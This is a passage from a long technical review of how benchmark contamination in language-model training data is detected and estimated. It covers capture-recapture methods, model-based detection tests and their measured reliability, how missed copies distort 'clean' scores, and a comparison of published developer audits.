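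With four or more inspectors, models that let some defects be harder to find than others did best, and the researchers recommended the jackknife. Allowing for differences in the inspectors' ability added little, possibly because all of them were experienced. Contamination detectors differ much more, so that result may not apply to them. Having more than about 12 defects did little to reduce the median error, which suggests that a large benchmark wouldn't remove the bias.

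Briand and colleagues then tried to correct the estimates using the typical error on other documents. For two inspectors and the Lincoln-Petersen type of model, this roughly tripled the variance. The correction also failed on individual documents. Estimates that had been far too low usually stayed too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high. An auditor who corrected one benchmark's estimate using the error on another would face the same problem.

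Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that unmet assumptions led to underestimates. In an experiment with spelling and grammar mistakes, they tried to reduce the bias by separating easily found errors from the rest. According to Briand and colleagues, grouping errors by whether more than 40% of inspectors had found them improved the estimates but left them too low. Putting errors found by only one inspector in a separate group made the estimates too high. The researchers formed these groups from the same inspection results they used for the estimate, whereas an auditor could group benchmark duplicates by their wording.

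The bias can also be upward. Briand and colleagues describe a later experiment by Runeson and Wohlin in which code inspectors found nearly all the defects and the estimates were consistently too high. The same happens in the invented benchmark, where the two detectors have found 105 of 107 contaminated items.

Literature reviewers use capture-recapture to estimate how many papers they have missed, and the estimates are often reassuringly low. In one review that Webster and Kemp discuss, two researchers searched about 8,000 papers and found 177 and 265 relevant ones, with 171 in common. They were estimated to have both missed about four. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, compared a database search with a hand search of a diabetes journal and estimated that two articles were missing,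 with an interval of zero to six. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles* reports an estimate of three missing articles for a review of trauma care that included 40.

None of these estimates was checked against a complete list, so they aren't evidence that the method is accurate. If an abstract doesn't mention the result that makes a paper relevant, two people reading that abstract will probably both reject the paper. Their lists could still overlap heavily, which would make the estimated number of missing papers small.

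### Choosing a second detector

Webster and Kemp recognize that both searchers may miss a group of items that is much harder to find, but they think a lower bound on the number missed is better than no estimate. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues would withhold the estimate if its assumption had no justification. In a benchmark audit, the choice between reporting and withholding the estimate depends largely on whether the auditor knows the direction of the bias.

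Two string searches will usually miss the same paraphrases and translations. Apart from chance error, their Lincoln-Petersen estimate is then a minimum for the number of contaminated items, and m/n2 is a maximum for the first search's recall. This maximum may be low enough to show that the first search is inadequate, but it can't show that the search is good. A string search and an embedding search differ more in their strengths, so their estimate may be more accurate, but the auditor can't be sure whether it is too high or too low.

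A safer approach is to design the audit so that the independence assumption holds, as *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) recommends. Random sampling can do this. Suppose an auditor draws 200 of the 1,000 benchmark items at random, and a deep search finds every contaminated item among them. Each contaminated item in the benchmark had the same chance of being on this second list, so the list has zero covariance with the overlap search. The share of the second list that the overlap search also found is then a fair estimate of the overlap search's recall, whatever kinds of contamination it tends to miss. An elusion test works in much the same way but samples only items that the overlap search has not flagged. If the deep search misses some contaminated items, the two lists can become dependent again, because those items are likely to be the same rewritten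 versions that the overlap search missed.

If random sampling is too expensive, the auditor can use planted copies to measure the dependence between the detectors. After running both detectors on the planted copies, the auditor knows how many both missed and can calculate the odds ratio for each type of alteration. These ratios give a more defensible range for the sensitivity analysis than a guess. Briand and colleagues recount a similar idea from software engineering. In 1972, Mills proposed that testers plant errors in a program and use the share they found to estimate the number of real errors. Musa and colleagues later objected that planted errors were much easier to find than natural ones. If planted benchmark copies are also much easier to find than real ones, the measured odds ratio could be wrong for the real ones.

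## What the trained model and its scores reveal

Planted copies, sampling and capture-recapture all require access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) checked the ten leading models on a public leaderboard in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* and found that no developer had disclosed the training data. An auditor can still test the finished model, because training on a text can change the probabilities the model assigns to it and the answers the model gives.

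| Test | What the auditor compares | Unit of the verdict | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item order | Probability of the published order and of shuffled orders | Benchmark | Memorized benchmark file |
| Token probability | Probability of an item's text and a threshold or reference | Item | Familiar wording |
| Completion | The model's continuation of an item and the real one | Item | Memorized wording |
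| Data Contamination Quiz | The model's choices between original items and paraphrases | Benchmark | Memorized wording |
| CoDeC | Confidence with and without other benchmark items in the prompt | Benchmark | Training on the benchmark or similar data |
| ConStat | Scores on the benchmark and on rewritten or fresh items | Benchmark | Inflated score |

None of these tests relies on finding a matching string in the corpus, so they can respond to copies that an overlap search missed. But they detect memorization or inflated scores, and an item can be in the corpus without causing either. Four of the six also give only one result for the whole benchmark, so they can't show how many of the contaminated items an overlap search also found, which capture-recapture requires.

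### What each test measures

Benchmark makers usually publish the items in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was never trained on the file should have no systematic preference for it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test:

1. Split the benchmark into blocks of consecutive items, for example 50 blocks of 20.
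2. For each block, take the log probability that the model assigns to the published order and subtract the average for shuffled orders.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

To measure the test's sensitivity, researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with known numbers of copies of ten test sets. The test detected none of the three sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For the sets that appeared ten or more times, every p-value was below one in a billion. In a follow-up with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four copies.

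The test found little evidence of contamination in four public models across eight benchmarks. The clearest sign was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, which is borderline after allowing for the number of tests. These results don't rule out scattered copies. If a thousand web pages each quote one item, the corpus never contains the items in their published order, so this test would find nothing, even though an overlap search could find every copy.

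Probability tests can examine items one at a time. The simplest flags an item if the model assigns its text an unusually high probability. A variant called Min-K% averages only the probabilities of the least likely tokens, on the theory that unfamiliar texts contain more unlikely words. Since common phrases are probable in any text, other versions compare the item's probability with that of a slightly altered copy, or with the probability a second model assigns to the same item.

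A completion test gives the model the beginning of an item and checks whether it produces the rest. Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu's Data Contamination Quiz tests whether the model can pick the original item from a list that also contains paraphrases. A model can pick correctly by chance, so the result is informative only over many items.

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) puts other items from the same benchmark in the prompt. These examples usually make a model more confident about the next item because they show the subject and format. If the model has memorized the benchmark, the examples can disrupt its recall and lower its confidence. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which confidence falls.

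ConStat compares scores instead of probabilities. It checks whether a model does better on a benchmark than its score on a reference set would predict. The reference set can be a rewritten version of the benchmark or a fresh set of similar items. Other models' scores on both sets show how much of the gap between the model's two scores comes from a difference in difficulty.

Score gaps come closest to what users of a benchmark care about, but they are noisy and have several possible causes. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared benchmark tasks for coding agents with matched control tasks. In the main test, which measured how well the agents located the right files, all the estimated gaps were positive, but every interval included zero. According to the paper, even a clear gap would not show that training contamination caused it.

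### How often the verdicts are correct

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection and identified eight assumptions behind the methods, such as that models assign higher probability to texts from their training data. They concluded that six of the eight often fail. The other two depend on conditions that make them hard to check.

They tested three of the assumptions on models with known training data, using up to 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts from each source. They measured accuracy as the chance that a training text gets a more suspicious score than a held-out one, so guessing would give 50%. On pretraining data, the averages they highlight for individual sources were between 49% and 53%. Results on finetuning data varied much more, and one probability test reached 99.4% on a medical dataset. When the training and held-out texts covered different subjects,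 accuracy depended mainly on which subject's text was easier to predict.

Methods that pool evidence across a dataset should do better, because many weak signals can add up. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested three such methods, CoDeC and two forms of dataset inference, on 25 models. Dataset inference combines several probability scores for each text and compares the suspect dataset with one the model was not trained on. Of the 335 verdicts from the three methods, 201 (60%) were correct.

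Standard dataset inference requires two datasets that differ only in whether the model trained on them. On OLMo 2, the auditors compared benchmarks' training and test splits. The method flagged the training splits of GSM8K, MMLU and DROP at all three model sizes, but the developers had trained only on GSM8K's. The false flags presumably came from differences in difficulty or style between the splits. The method got 12 of 18 verdicts right and CoDeC got 9, while a rule that never flagged anything would have got 15. Standard dataset inference also missed the training split of a medical exam benchmark in every medical model tested.

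Post-hoc dataset inference uses synthetic text as its comparison set. With benchmark-sized datasets, the synthetic text was easy to tell from the real text, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. The number of correct verdicts rose to 23 when the comparison text came from a generator trained on far more data. CoDeC separated broad types of data but gave nearly the same score to the training and test splits of one corpus. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* therefore recommends using CoDeC to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers.

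### What a negative result can rule out

A test that finds no contamination is informative only if it would probably have found some. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate that probability in advance. Suppose a share α of m items is contaminated, and contamination raises an item's suspicion score by e standard deviations on average. The mean score then rises by αe standard deviations. The standard error of the mean is 1/√m, so the signal is αe√m standard errors. For an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-positive rate, the signal must be about 2.49. The smallest detectable share is therefore about

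α = 2.49 / (e√m).

To measure e, four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension questions were inserted into the training data of a small model with 160 million parameters. Verbatim copies raised the suspicion score by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70 and copies with shuffled word order by 0.44. Inserting only the answers had no measurable effect.

In the invented benchmark, 47 of the 940 unflagged items (5%) are contaminated. If all 47 had left as strong a trace as the verbatim copies in this experiment, the test would detect contamination among the 940 items about 46% of the time. With the weaker trace of paraphrases, the chance falls to 28%. Larger models usually memorize more, which would make detection more likely. But the formula assumes that the auditor knows exactly how clean items score, and it overestimated the detection rate at the small sample sizes it produced.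 The actual rate was below the planned 80% in all nine valid trials. Simulating the test on known data gave more reliable sample sizes.

Shihab and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the contaminated share, which would be more useful than a yes-or-no verdict for estimating misses. The bound is valid, but it never rose above zero in their audits of 512 items. Few benchmarks are large enough to prove that even 10% to 20% of their items were contaminated, which would take about 3,500 to 79,000 items, depending on how strongly training affected the scores.

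The calculation also needs clean items that match the benchmark. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that benchmark makers set aside a random sample of items when they release a benchmark. The way items were chosen could then not explain any later difference between the public and reserved items. ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no such reserve, so evidence about them has to be indirect.

### Completing text that a filter removed

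Completion tests have produced some of the clearest evidence that string matching misses copies that affect a model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, ran the following experiment with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters:

1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document and recorded every case in which it produced the next 25 exactly. For the largest model, this gave 175,813 sequences of 50 tokens.
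3. They removed these sequences from the data with an n-gram filter.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the filtered data and repeated the completion test.

When the filter removed only exact 50-token matches, the new models still completed up to about 40% of the sequences. When it removed any window sharing five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the share fell to about 1%. The researchers searched the original data for a few randomly chosen sequences that had survived filtering, and every one had near-duplicates that the filter had missed.

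The experiment shows that near-duplicates can teach a model the exact wording of a text that the filter has removed, but the 40% isn't a miss rate for benchmark copies. The exact filter was the weakest one tested, and a model had already memorized the sequences, so they probably had more near-duplicates than ordinary text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) used the same selection method on another model, and its results included many software licences and other boilerplate.

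A model can complete a text correctly even when its training data contained no copy. After the strictest filtering, many of the remaining completions were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. An auditor using completion as evidence should therefore choose parts of an item that a model couldn't work out from the rest.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer could deliberately evade n-gram checks. They finetuned models on many altered copies of a recent text, replacing tokens often enough that no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the text verbatim when about half the tokens in each copy were random.

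Completion tests can also reveal problems in commercial models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a bug in public software. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task never mentioned, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced it.

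OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description in some cases. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases.

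This is strong evidence that training data included material from some tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many, so the audit provides no estimate of the contaminated share. The audit also doesn't show that the benchmark file itself was in the training data, since the fixes are also in public code repositories. That distinction doesn't matter if contamination is defined by content.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. A model's lower score on the newer benchmark could therefore reflect faulty tasks as well as less contamination.

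### How misses distort the clean score

The estimated performance gain compares a model's score on the full benchmark with its score on the unflagged items, which it assumes are clean. In the invented benchmark, the contaminated items that the search missed roughly halved the estimate. In general, the size of this effect depends on the search's recall and on how much of the benchmark is contaminated.

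Suppose a share c of the items is contaminated, contamination adds g points to a model's accuracy on each of them, and the search has recall r and no false positives. Contamination then raises the full score by gc. The search flags a share rc of the benchmark and leaves 1 − rc. The missed items make up c(1 − r) of the benchmark, so the contaminated share of the unflagged part is

u = c(1 − r) / (1 − rc).

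This raises the "clean" score by gu. The comparison therefore shows a difference of g(c − u) instead of gc. Substituting for u gives

g(c − u) = gc × r(1 − c) / (1 − rc).

The last fraction is the share of the true inflation that the comparison reveals.

| Contaminated share | Recall 30% | Recall 60% | Recall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 59% | 90% |
| 20% | 26% | 55% | 88% |
| 50% | 18% | 43% | 82% |
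| 90% | 4% | 13% | 47% |

When little of the benchmark is contaminated, the revealed share is close to the search's recall. The revealed share shrinks as contamination spreads, because the unflagged items become more like the flagged ones. If every item is contaminated, comparing the two groups reveals nothing, however good the search is.

The table assumes that missed copies help the model as much as found ones. If the gain is g₁ points for found items and g₂ for missed ones, the true inflation is c(r × g₁ + (1 − r) × g₂), and the comparison gives rc(g₁ − u × g₂). The results below use c = 0.2, r = 0.3 and g₁ = 30.

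| Gain on missed items | True inflation | Inflation shown |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 6.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 points | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 0 points | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |

The comparison shows between 1.5 and 1.8 points in all three cases, so a small measured effect can't show that missed copies are harmless.

### Whether missed copies still affect the score

There is good evidence that a model can lose the benefit of copies of test questions that appeared early in its training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks into training data, repeating each one 4 to 144 times, and kept 10,000 questions out for comparison. They measured the amount of training against the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per model parameter. Developers now often train on more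 than ten times that.

With the recommended amount of training data, a few copies of a question had large effects. A model with 774 million parameters scored 65% on questions that appeared four times in its training data and 49% on the others. But when a model with 124 million parameters trained on 15 times the recommended amount, even 12 copies spread through the data made no significant difference. In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies early and continued training on new data. After a further five times the recommended amount, even questions repeated 144 times no longer had an accuracy advantage.

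They found similar forgetting in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Inserting four copies of each question from four benchmarks partway through training raised the model's scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

These results make single copies early in pretraining look fairly harmless, but the experiments used only verbatim copies in pretraining data, so they don't cover every kind of miss. Copies spread evenly through training had more effect than the same number bunched together, and forgetting was incomplete when the model kept training on the same 100 million tokens. On a fixed amount of data, larger models also gained more from each copy. The advantage from four copies was 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion.

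Copies in post-training data are a greater concern because little training follows them. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this stage with MuSR's murder mysteries. They finetuned three models either on 10,000 ordinary examples or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates, which were four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR items. They then tested the models on those 125 items and on another 125 with no duplicates in the finetuning data. The table shows how far the models trained on duplicates outscored the others after ten passes through the data.

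| Model | Items with duplicates | Items without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

All six differences are statistically significant. The results are compatible with those of Bordt and colleagues, because the model saw each of the 125 items 40 times in rewritten form (four versions, ten passes) and was tested straight afterwards. An auditor with limited time should therefore care more about recall in post-training data than in the first part of pretraining.

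The size of the gains is less certain. The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples came from MBPP, and Olmo 3's data had no known duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment doesn't show that real MuSR scores are inflated. The duplicates also made up 5% of the finetuning data, because all 125 items had duplicates in it.

After five passes, the two versions of Olmo 3 scored about the same on items without duplicates. Part of the later gap arose because the version trained on ordinary data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The effect also varied by benchmark. In separate experiments that finetuned on half of a benchmark, semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one set lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

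If gains do spread to items without duplicates, even a perfect search can't identify a clean part of the benchmark. Suppose contamination raises accuracy by g points on contaminated items and h points on the rest. If c is the contaminated share of the whole benchmark and u is the contaminated share of the unflagged items, the full score rises by gc + h(1 − c). Comparing it with the score on unflagged items reveals only (g − h)(c − u) of that rise, because both scores include the h points. In the Olmo 3 experiment, half the items had duplicates, so the total inflation was about 14 points. With perfect recall, the comparison would reveal less than 3 of them.

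A comparison with fresh items can fail in the same way. Training on the duplicates might raise a model's scores on newly written murder mysteries in the MuSR format as much as on the old ones, leaving no gap for a test like ConStat to detect. An auditor could instead compare against a different benchmark of the same skill, but the detective puzzles that Spiesberger and colleagues chose were too hard for Olmo 3 to reveal much about whether it had improved. Qwen3 improved modestly on them after training on the duplicates, so some of its gain on MuSR may have been genuine.

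## What published audits do and do not show

Most developers who publish a contamination figure report how much their search found but don't estimate how much it missed. Published audits differ widely in which data developers searched and what they counted, and both affect what readers can infer about the misses.

### From GPT-3 to Llama 3

OpenAI audited GPT-3 because a bug had stopped its filter from working on long documents, which left overlaps with the benchmarks in the training data. The developers searched again after training, and in a quarter of the benchmarks they flagged more than half of the items. Leaving out the flagged items barely changed most scores, so the developers concluded that contamination had had little effect. But this comparison is least informative for heavily contaminated benchmarks, because many of their unflagged items are likely to be contaminated too.

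For GPT-4, OpenAI flagged 25% of HumanEval and warned that a small difference between a test item and a training text could hide a match. It didn't estimate how often this happened. It also didn't check the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a late training stage, because it thought such a small dataset was unlikely to contain any particular test question.

Meta's audit of Llama 2 reported evidence of inflated scores on only two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports contamination in 85% of HellaSwag and 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. For MMLU and HumanEval, the search flagged so many items that Meta couldn't estimate the effect on scores. None of these four audits measured recall.

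### Rates for open corpora

*Infini-gram mini* searches publicly downloadable corpora for test items from 24 benchmarks. The corpora are the Pile, DCLM-baseline (17 terabytes of filtered web text) and recent snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The paper samples up to 1,000 items per benchmark and counts an item as "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character substrings occur in the corpus. In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the sampled items from MMLU, 32.6% from ARC-Challenge and 40.1% from SQuAD, a reading test, were dirty. The rate was zero for HumanEval and HellaSwag.

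An LLM judge then classed the dirty items. Depending on the corpus, 1% to 3% were false positives, 58% to 83% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 11% to 30% appeared without the answer. The audit therefore gives a good idea of precision, but it has no figure for recall. The developers warn that their case-sensitive exact matching may miss items with small differences.

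When an overlap search finds no dirty items, the corpus may still contain solutions to the benchmark's problems. *Infini-gram mini* found no dirty HumanEval or MBPP items in the Pile, but Riddell and colleagues found apparent solutions to about 20 HumanEval problems and 18 MBPP problems in the Pile's GitHub section. The results don't conflict, because *Infini-gram mini* searched for questions and Riddell and colleagues searched for solutions.

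The SQuAD figures can overstate or understate contamination. For reading tests, the audit matched the passages, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so the 40.1% figure doesn't mean that 40.1% of the questions had leaked. The Pile includes English Wikipedia, yet the search of the Pile found only 2.8% of the passages dirty. Wikipedia's editors had probably changed many of the passages after they were copied into SQuAD, and differences in formatting may have hidden others.

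The largest gap between audits is for HellaSwag. Meta found 85% of the benchmark in its training data, while *Infini-gram mini* reports zero for every corpus it lists. Meta counted any matching run of eight tokens as overlap and chose the contamination threshold that gave the largest effect on scores. Much of the gap probably comes from that looser rule, although the corpora also differ.

*Infini-gram mini* also has a public bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, with results from the same search on newer snapshots. The table shows the share of dirty items in GSM8K and in MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K problems translated into other languages.

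| Common Crawl snapshot (year and week) | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, week 5 | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| 2025, week 8 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 2025, week 13 | 6.9% | 35.6% |
| 2025, week 18 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2025, week 21 | 74.2% | 72.8% |
| 2025, week 26 | 7.3% | 6.0% |

A jump from 0.7% to 74.2% and back to 7.3% suggests that the crawler picked up one or a few pages containing most of the test set. The week 13 figures fit the same explanation. In that snapshot, 89 MGSM problems were dirty. If the audit used MGSM's English version, about 67 of them should appear in its sample of 1,000 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The audit found 69 dirty problems in that sample, so a single page of MGSM problems could account for nearly all of them.

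Misses can cluster in the same way. If the page responsible for the 74.2% had printed the problems in capitals, the case-sensitive search could have missed hundreds of items at once, so an elusion rate measured on one snapshot is a poor estimate of the rate on the next.

The average across the six snapshots, about 16%, also understates the exposure of a model trained on all of them. If the audit used the same GSM8K sample each time, at least 74.2% of the items appear in the combined data. The share could be as high as 94.9%, the sum of the six rates, if no item was dirty in more than one snapshot.

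### Copies outside the search

*Olmo 3* is the best-documented case of contamination that a better matching rule wouldn't have prevented. Its developers disclose that the first version of their search missed SQuAD v2 because of a preprocessing fault and that they had processed DROP incorrectly. They focused decontamination on the data for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more selective data, and on the data for long-document training, which came from the same sources. They chose these stages because models seem to memorize most strongly near the end of training. They set the search's threshold by reading many examples, aiming to balance precision and recall, but give no recall figure.

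Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles, covering at least 49.5% of the test set, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3's Instruct model. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error. The researchers noticed the copies while looking for semantic duplicates, but an ordinary n-gram search of that dataset against ZebraLogic would have found them too. The Olmo team's reason for concentrating on midtraining applies even more strongly to reinforcement learning, which comes later.

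The copies may well have raised the model's score. In a separate experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of ZebraLogic. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on those puzzles and by 6.5 points on the other half. These gains aren't an estimate of the original error's effect, because the experiment added worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5 and started from a model that had presumably already trained on some of the puzzles.

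Outsiders could discover the error in Olmo 3 only because the Olmo team had released its training data. A closed developer could have made the same mistake, and nobody outside the company could search for the copies. Known errors are therefore concentrated among developers who release their data, and it would be unfair to conclude from this one that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than closed models.

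*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar gap in its own data. The researchers' script checked other sources for contamination but skipped ProofWriter, a collection of logic problems, because they assumed they were using it only for evaluation. They had also drawn training data from it. Of 450 logic test items, 175 (38.9%) shared a 13-gram with the training data, while the mathematics and common-sense tests had no such overlap. Decontaminating a larger draw from ProofWriter removed 782 items and kept 544, so 59% of the draw had overlapped.

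Removing the contaminated items changed the scores of models in the study by 0.7 to 22.2 points. Such uneven contamination can change which training method appears to work best, as well as inflating every score.

Copies planted in every raw dataset, including those that the developers assumed were safe, would have revealed both gaps.

### Documents, matches and questions

In NVIDIA's audit for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the removed samples made up about 0.09% of the post-training data but matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked. More than a quarter of the removed samples (5,878) were for reinforcement learning.

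The overall 6.0% combines benchmarks with very different match rates. NVIDIA found matches for a quarter of MATH-500 and about 15% of both IFBench (following instructions) and KernelBench (writing code for graphics processors). About a tenth of MMLU-Pro matched, but that was 1,254 of the 1,808 matched questions. Without MMLU-Pro, the overall share would be about 3%. Eight benchmarks, most of them recent tests of agents or expert knowledge, had no matches.

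Some of the removed samples were altered versions of benchmark items. Terminal-Bench tasks appeared almost word for word inside longer prompts for training agents, but with different file paths. Questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark, appeared as copies, paraphrases, and problems whose solutions include the benchmark answer as an intermediate step.

These figures describe contamination that NVIDIA removed before training, so the remaining concern is what the pipeline missed. Dividing the 1,808 matched questions by the judge's recall on planted copies, 79.1% to 87.5%, gives about 2,070 to 2,290 affected questions, which suggests the pipeline missed roughly 260 to 480. Including copies that never reached the judge would raise this estimate. Accounting for questions with several copies would lower it, because NVIDIA measured recall per copy and each copy is another chance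 to detect the question.

*K2-Horizon* reports the number of contaminated documents and matches, but not the number of distinct questions. The developers scanned their training data for items from 208 benchmarks and removed contamination for the 18 on which they report scores. They removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches, where each match pairs one document with one benchmark item. Another 8,462 documents in two datasets were still awaiting removal when they compiled the figures. At most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset were contaminated.

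That document rate is compatible with almost any number of contaminated questions. For MATH-500, the team removed 1,619 matches in 1,462 documents. At least one document must match two different problems, so the search found at least two of the benchmark's 500 problems. The document rate would be the same if the search had found all 500, with an average of about three matching documents each.

About 172,000 of the matches, or 87%, were nearly exact, scoring at least 0.95 when the threshold was 0.85. This could mean that most copies in the data are nearly exact, or only that the search finds few of the less exact ones.

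The second possibility is a particular concern for *K2-Horizon* because about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data are synthetic. A model wrote some of this new text from a question and several web documents. If one of those documents quoted a test question, the new text could contain a paraphrase that the search would miss.

Someone who tests a K2-Horizon model on a benchmark outside the 18 can't assume that the developers removed matches for it, even if they scanned for them.

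*FLUX* (2026), which describes a pretraining dataset, reports an even smaller share of documents with matches. Its search for nine benchmarks found matches in 243 of about 62 million documents, or 0.0004%. MMLU accounted for 117 of those documents and 322 matches, so the search found at most 322 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions. That is 2.3%, which is still low but nearly 6,000 times the share of documents. The paper calls the cleaned data "contamination-free", but neither figure covers reworded questions, so the data may still contain contamination that the search could not detect.

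A loose search can create a different kind of false assurance. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks, flagged any document that shared at least one 13-gram with a test item. It describes its counts as upper bounds on leakage because many partial matches are harmless, but acknowledges that the search can't rule out paraphrases. The counts are upper bounds on verbatim leakage of at least 13 words. They would bound all leakage only if the false alarms outnumbered the misses, which nobody can know without estimating both.

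Differences in data and definitions make it hard to compare even audits that count questions. The bulletin's figures for MATH-500 range from 0.6% in the Pile to 8.2% in the week 26 snapshot, while NVIDIA found matches for a quarter of the benchmark. NVIDIA's judge also accepted paraphrases, translations and some problems with changed numbers, so the gap doesn't show that web pages are cleaner than post-training data.

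### What developers disclose

Many developers publish no overlap figures. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 30 developers and found that nine reported on the overlap between their training data and public tests. Four had released their training data, and five had published their methods and statistics. The researchers learned about three more by contacting them. *K2-Horizon* and NVIDIA's audit show that some developers now disclose a good deal, but determining whether the share of developers reporting overlap has risen would require another count of those that publish nothing.

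The organizers of CONDA, a 2024 workshop on data contamination, set up a public database to which anyone could submit evidence about a model or dataset. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 91 contaminated sources. A developer can use the database to check whether someone has already reported a problem with a benchmark. But because the contributors chose what to examine, the number of entries can't be turned into a contamination rate, and an entry may be missing only because nobody examined that case.

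Some closed developers supplement their overlap searches with tests of the finished model. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, some leakage is inevitable even though Anthropic filters its training corpus, including the images. For SWE-bench, another Claude model compares each of the tested model's solutions with the official one and rates it for memorization from 0 to 1. These ratings can identify suspicious solutions, but they can't show how many test items got past the corpus filter, because a model doesn't memorize everything in its training data.

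Outsiders can test a closed developer's filter if the developer describes it well enough to reproduce. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with Anthropic's pipeline for Claude Opus 4.5, using Olmo 3's data. The pipeline's low removal rate is evidence that it misses some kinds of duplicates, but it doesn't show how many duplicates remain in Anthropic's own data, which may contain a different mix of copies.

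Contamination can also go unreported for a long time. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the benchmark became a standard measure of progress in software engineering. OpenAI did not publish its audit of models from three companies until 18 months later. All three models reproduced memorized details of some tasks, so material from those tasks had got past whatever filters the companies used.

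### The audits compared

Only two audits in the table, NVIDIA's and the one by Spiesberger and colleagues, report any recall figures, and neither measured the recall of its whole search.

| Audit | Data examined | Unit | Main result | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Pretraining data | Items | Over half flagged in a quarter of benchmarks | Not measured |
| GPT-4 | Pretraining data | Items | 25% of HumanEval flagged | Not measured, but OpenAI warned of misses |
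| Llama 2 | Pretraining data | Items | Evidence of inflated scores on two benchmarks | Not measured |
| Llama 3 | Pretraining data | Items | 85% of HellaSwag flagged | Not measured |
| *Infini-gram mini* | Open web corpora | Sampled items | 0% to 40.1% dirty in DCLM-baseline | None reported; 1% to 3% false positives |
| *Olmo 3* | Mainly midtraining and long-context data | Documents | First version missed SQuAD v2 | No figure; threshold set by reading examples |
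| Spiesberger and colleagues | Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data | Items | At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic copied exactly | At least 96% for the judge on equivalent or exact pairs, lower on subsets; whole search unknown |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | The study's own training data | Items | 38.9% of logic items overlapped | None reported |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Post-training data | Samples and questions | 0.09% of samples removed, matching 6.0% of questions | 79.1% and 87.5% for the judge on planted copies |
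| *K2-Horizon* | All training data | Documents and matches | At most 0.026% of documents in any dataset | None reported; paraphrases and translations missed |
| *FLUX* | About 62 million pretraining documents | Documents and matches | 243 documents (0.0004%) | None reported |
| OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified | Three finished models | Examples | Each model recalled details of some tasks | None reported |
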